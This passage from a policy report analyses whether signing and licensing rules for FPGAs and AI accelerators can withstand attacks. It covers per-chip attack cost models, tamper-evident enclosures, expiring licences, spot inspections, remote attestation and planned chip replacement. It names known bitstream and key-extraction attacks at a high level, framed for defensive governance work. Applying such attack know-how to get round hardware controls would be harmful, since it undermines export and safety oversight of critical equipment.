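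The argument from scale depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, so a control still largely works if only a few owners' chips escape it. But an owner may need only one FPGA to run a forbidden radio design, and the difficulty of attacking 10,000 chips does not prevent that.

### The cost of unlocking one chip or 10,000

The two cases can be compared with a simple model. If an attack costs F to develop and c to repeat on each chip, the total for n chips is

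C(n) = F + c × n

The average cost per chip is F/n + c, so development costs matter less as the number of chips grows.

Suppose either kind of attack costs $300,000 to develop, enough to pay a small team for several months. One uses a logic flaw, such as a way to skip the signature check, after which loading an altered bitstream costs $10 per chip in labour. The other is a physical attack that takes two days per chip in a rented laboratory at $1,500 a day. All these prices are assumptions, and the model excludes chips that the attacker breaks.

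| | Logic flaw | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of each chip after that | $10 | $3,000 |
| Total for 1 chip | $300,010 | $303,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $400,000 | $30,300,000 |
| Average for each of 10,000 chips | $40 | $3,030 |

The two attacks cost almost the same for one chip, but for 10,000 chips the physical attack costs about 76 times as much as the other. It also takes 20,000 laboratory days, which is almost 55 years in one laboratory or nearly three years in 20 laboratories.

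Now suppose that an unlocked chip is worth $2,000 more to its owner than a locked one. The attack pays only if c is below $2,000, and then only if the owner has more than this number of chips:

n = F / ($2,000 − c)

The attack using the logic flaw breaks even at $300,000 / $1,990, or about 150.8 chips, so it pays from the 151st chip. The physical attack never pays, because unlocking each chip costs more than the owner gains. In this example, the argument from scale works only against the physical attack.

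The result depends heavily on the assumption that a physical attack takes days per chip. Once Lohrke and colleagues had mapped the key memory of an UltraScale chip, they could extract a key in less than 15 minutes. At that speed, one microscope running continuously could extract keys from 10,000 chips in 104 days. If the microscope cost $400 an hour, each extraction would cost $100, close to the price of a logic attack.

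That laser attack would not defeat a signature check, because the chip does not hold the signing key. No known attack has got past an FPGA's signature check by disturbing or editing its circuits, so the cost of one is unknown. Petrie and Aarne report that on other devices, the most common physical attack on signed boot is to replace the firmware and disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment of the check. If this worked on an FPGA, someone might build a cheap circuit board to automate it. The cost per chip could then be low even though the attack is physical.

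The model also includes a development cost for every attacker. But once somebody publishes a working method, the next owner pays only c. For a logic flaw, c is $10, so the attack is worthwhile even for one chip. A regulator therefore has to plan for the cost after publication, which may be far lower than what the flaw's discoverer paid.

AI tools are likely to reduce the cost of finding flaws, although most of the evidence from 2026 is about software. Testing an FPGA engine remains slow because a real chip has to load each bitstream. But researchers found Starbleed partly by studying public manuals, and AI can read those without waiting for a chip. In the example above, cutting the development cost to $30,000 would make the logic attack pay off from the 16th chip. The same tools could help vendors by doing much of the signal labelling that slows some formal proofs. A proof can prevent a flaw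 only in chips not yet made, but an attacker can use a newly discovered flaw on every vulnerable chip already sold.

### Tamper resistance in proposals for AI chips

Research on controlling chips that are in their owners' hands has focused mainly on AI accelerators. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a small "guarantee processor" that checks how an accelerator is used. A secure enclosure around both would wipe their secrets if someone tried to open it, and could also permanently disable the accelerator. They want the design to withstand attacks even by states, but accept that early versions may be less secure and might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

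The kind of enclosure needed depends on its purpose. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking how someone has used an accelerator, as long as no one could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Preventing forbidden use is harder, because the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the attacker gets around the control. A signing rule for FPGAs is meant to prevent forbidden use, so if the enclosure only records tampering, the rule depends on someone finding the evidence and punishing the owner.

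*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, but likewise says they must be paired with enforcement. Enclosures that respond to tampering already exist for small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne count four with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken these four, though it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Most FPGAs run cooler, but they are used in a much wider range of products, each with its own circuit board.

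#### Thousands of checks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of checks into each accelerator instead of protecting one check with a strong enclosure. Each "security block" controls a small but necessary part of the chip and enables it only after verifying a signed licence. The blocks hold only a public key, fixed in their wiring, so there is no secret to extract and no key fuse to tamper with.

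A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. The benefit comes from repetition. Suppose an attacker can disturb any one block successfully 99 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of defeating 1,000 blocks at once is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Petrie wants to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, a goal that suits large-scale control. Petrie treats a state openly attacking its own chips as a harder case.

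An FPGA vendor could borrow the idea by dividing the fabric into many regions, each of which checks the design's signature before it starts. In the JustSTART attack, one unsigned command started the whole design, but with separate checks it would not have started any region. However, 1,000 identical blocks would share any mistake in their logic, so an attacker who found one could exploit it in all of them. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different block designs on each chip.

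Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once engineers add glitch detectors and protection against side-channel attacks. Side-channel protection matters less for Petrie's main design, because it guards secrets and these blocks hold none, but glitch detectors would still take up space.

#### How ready these controls are

Several of these proposals treat the chip as only one part of the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways for countries to check each other's use of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, and two rely on separate devices, such as sensors that measure power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to get around the three technical methods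 until researchers make substantial progress.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls strong protection against tampering essential, possibly including tampering by states. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) reported that most mechanisms for enforcing rules on chips were still policy proposals rather than designs that engineers could build.

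*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, already contained many of these ideas. It warned that commercial security features are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It proposed making chips tamper-evident first and tamper-proof in later generations, and estimated that leading firms could develop adequate protection in 18 months to four years. Counted from the report's publication, that range runs from mid-2025 to January 2028. The estimate assumed a serious effort by those firms, so missing the earlier date would not show that the work is harder than expected.

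### Making owners install repairs

To deal with owners who refuse patches, the proposals for AI chips would make a chip stop working without regular approval. In CNAS's plan, a security module would block any chip with outdated firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update about every three months.

Petrie and Aarne explain how this could work without an internet connection. The authority issues a signed licence that expires and specifies the oldest firmware version the chip may use. The owner can deliver the licence by any route, including by hand. If the licence expires or the firmware is too old, the guarantee processor stops the accelerator, so an owner who refuses the patch loses the use of the chip.

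Approvals for FPGA designs could expire in the same way. Petrie's security blocks avoid the need for a trustworthy clock by counting operations:

1. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block verifies the licence and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero.

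An FPGA could count the clock cycles of the design it runs. At 200 million cycles a second, 90 days of continuous use would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles, which fits in a 51-bit counter. Slowing the clock would make the licence last longer but would not let the owner do more work.

Petrie's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. That may be acceptable in a data centre, where chips run for long periods and staff can fetch new licences, but a radio or a car must start many times, often while offline. An FPGA in such a product would have to keep its allowance while switched off, in memory the owner could not reset.

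Licences would also let the authority, or someone who stole its keys, stop equipment that people depend on. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each use of the keys and giving different batches of chips different keys. These precautions would matter even more for FPGAs, which control aircraft and factories as well as computers.

Licensing makes owners install repairs, but this helps only if the flaw can be repaired. The AI proposals assume that much of the control logic is in firmware. On UltraScale chips, the logic that checks signatures is in fixed silicon, so an update could not correct it. The authority could stop issuing licences to vulnerable chips, but this would fail if the attack also bypassed the licence check.

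### Where FPGAs come into these proposals

None of the 20 mechanisms that Ansari assesses controls which circuits a reconfigurable chip may load. The published summary of the CNAS report doesn't mention FPGAs, and says the report's mechanisms should apply mainly to specialised AI chips in data centres. Baker and colleagues limit their study to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

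Lawmakers have focused on the same hardware. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The bill would require high-performance AI chips to have security features before export, possibly including regular location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of tampering.

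Petrie and Aarne discuss FPGAs as parts of the control system, and suggest that an FPGA could run some or all of the guarantee processor's logic. Outsiders could examine its configuration, and the FPGA's regular structure might make physical inspection easier. Engineers could also vary the configuration without changing what it does, which would make it harder to hide a useful back door in the chip.

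A control system built this way would inherit the weaknesses of FPGA bitstream protection. An owner who could load another bitstream could replace the circuit meant to monitor the accelerator. If the FPGA were an UltraScale chip that enforced signatures but not encryption, the JustSTART attack would be enough to do this. The enclosure would then have to keep the owner away from the FPGA's configuration ports and bitstream memory.

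Lessons from AI accelerators may also not carry over to FPGAs because the two are used in different places. The large numbers of accelerators needed for advanced AI are mostly in data centres, where inspectors can find them. Even so, Petrie and colleagues accept that their approach could govern only the AI development that uses the most computing power, and that some chips will always remain uncontrolled. FPGAs are scattered through ordinary equipment, often one or two to a board, so inspectors could be unable to reach a much larger share of them. A signing rule would be easier to supervise if it covered only large FPGAs in data centres.

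### Seals and spot checks

Tamper-evident enclosures would help against physical attacks that otherwise leave no trace. The UltraScale chip in the laser-heating experiment needed no preparation, so an inspector might see nothing wrong with it afterwards. If it had been inside a sealed enclosure, the attacker would have had to open or forge the seal. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some older seals used for nuclear monitoring, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without detection.

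Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips shows signs of tampering and an inspector chooses k at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Suppose an owner has tampered with 500 of 10,000 chips (f = 0.05). Checking 60 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to 6 percent. Spot checks therefore detect tampering reliably only when it affects many chips.

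Inspections backed by fines can also make an attack unprofitable, even if it costs almost nothing to carry out. If unlocking 500 chips makes each worth an extra $2,000, the owner gains $1 million. With a 95 percent chance of discovery and a $10 million fine, the expected fine is $9.5 million. The authority would need a register from which to choose chips for inspection, and it would have to investigate owners who reported many chips as lost.

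This calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise an unlocked chip, but a logic attack may leave no trace. The owner of an SRAM-based FPGA can load a forbidden design through a port, use it, and then restart the chip with an approved one. The flash memory still holds the approved file, and the seal stays intact if the port is outside the enclosure. Inspections therefore cover much of what physical attacks make possible, but the cheaper logic attacks need another kind of check.

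### Remote attestation and unique keys

With remote attestation, a chip sends the authority a signed report of what it has loaded. This is separate from the authority's signature on the design. The authority sends a fresh random number r, and the chip replies with

σ = Sign(kᵢ, h ‖ r)

Here kᵢ is a private key stored only in chip i, h is a hash of the loaded bitstream, and ‖ means the chip joins the two values before signing them. The authority verifies the signature σ with the chip's public key and looks up h in its list of approved designs. The random number prevents the owner from resending an old report.

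Attestation could expose a design that got past the signature check, as long as the circuit that computes the hash is separate from the one the attacker bypassed. Attestation would also have to record every partial bitstream that enters through ICAP; otherwise, the chip would keep reporting only the approved loader.

Owners could try to load an approved design whenever a request arrived, then switch back. Detecting this would require a log on the chip of everything it had loaded, which the owner could not erase. Chips that never replied or had no network connection would need an inspection.

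Companies already use attestation on their own equipment. According to CNAS, Google uses on-chip features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Google wants the results to be accurate, whereas the owner of a restricted chip may want to falsify them. Ansari rates attestation with commercial technology as a near-term option, but thinks a version strong enough for governance needs further research.

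The main drawback is that attestation puts a secret back into a chip that otherwise needs only a public key. An owner who extracts the attestation key can forge any report from the chip.

Giving each chip a unique attestation key limits this damage, because the owner has to repeat the extraction on each chip and the cost model for physical attacks applies. If all chips shared one key, extracting it once would let an owner falsify reports for every chip. Whether unique keys are enough depends on whether an extraction takes days or 15 minutes. They do not help against a logic flaw that lets the owner alter the report before the chip signs it.

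These measures also require trusting the factory. A manufacturer could keep copies of the keys it installs or leave in a hidden test mode like the one in the ProASIC3. Chips could generate their own private keys, but someone would still have to check that they did so correctly. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique can adequately verify how a chip was made, and recommends combining several.

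### Planned replacement

When a flaw is in silicon and no setting avoids it, the only complete remedy is a new chip. Baker and colleagues accept that insecure AI chips may need replacing. Competition would drive much of the replacement of AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with new built-in controls would displace older ones in the most advanced AI development within 3.7 to 7.9 years of a manufacturer starting work on the controls. Adding the controls to new designs would take up to four years of that, and the rest is the time older accelerators take to become uncompetitive.

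FPGA owners have less reason to upgrade a factory or aircraft controller that still works. Replacing the chip can also mean designing a new circuit board and testing the whole product again. If owners replaced 5 percent of the remaining chips each year, about 60 percent of the original chips would still be in use after ten years.

A regulator could set an end date for each chip family when it goes on sale, so manufacturers could plan for the cost. It could also require earlier replacement where a forbidden design would do the most harm. But an end date would not stop an owner from keeping a retired chip, or selling it to someone who wanted one with a known flaw, so the regulator would also have to collect or destroy old chips.
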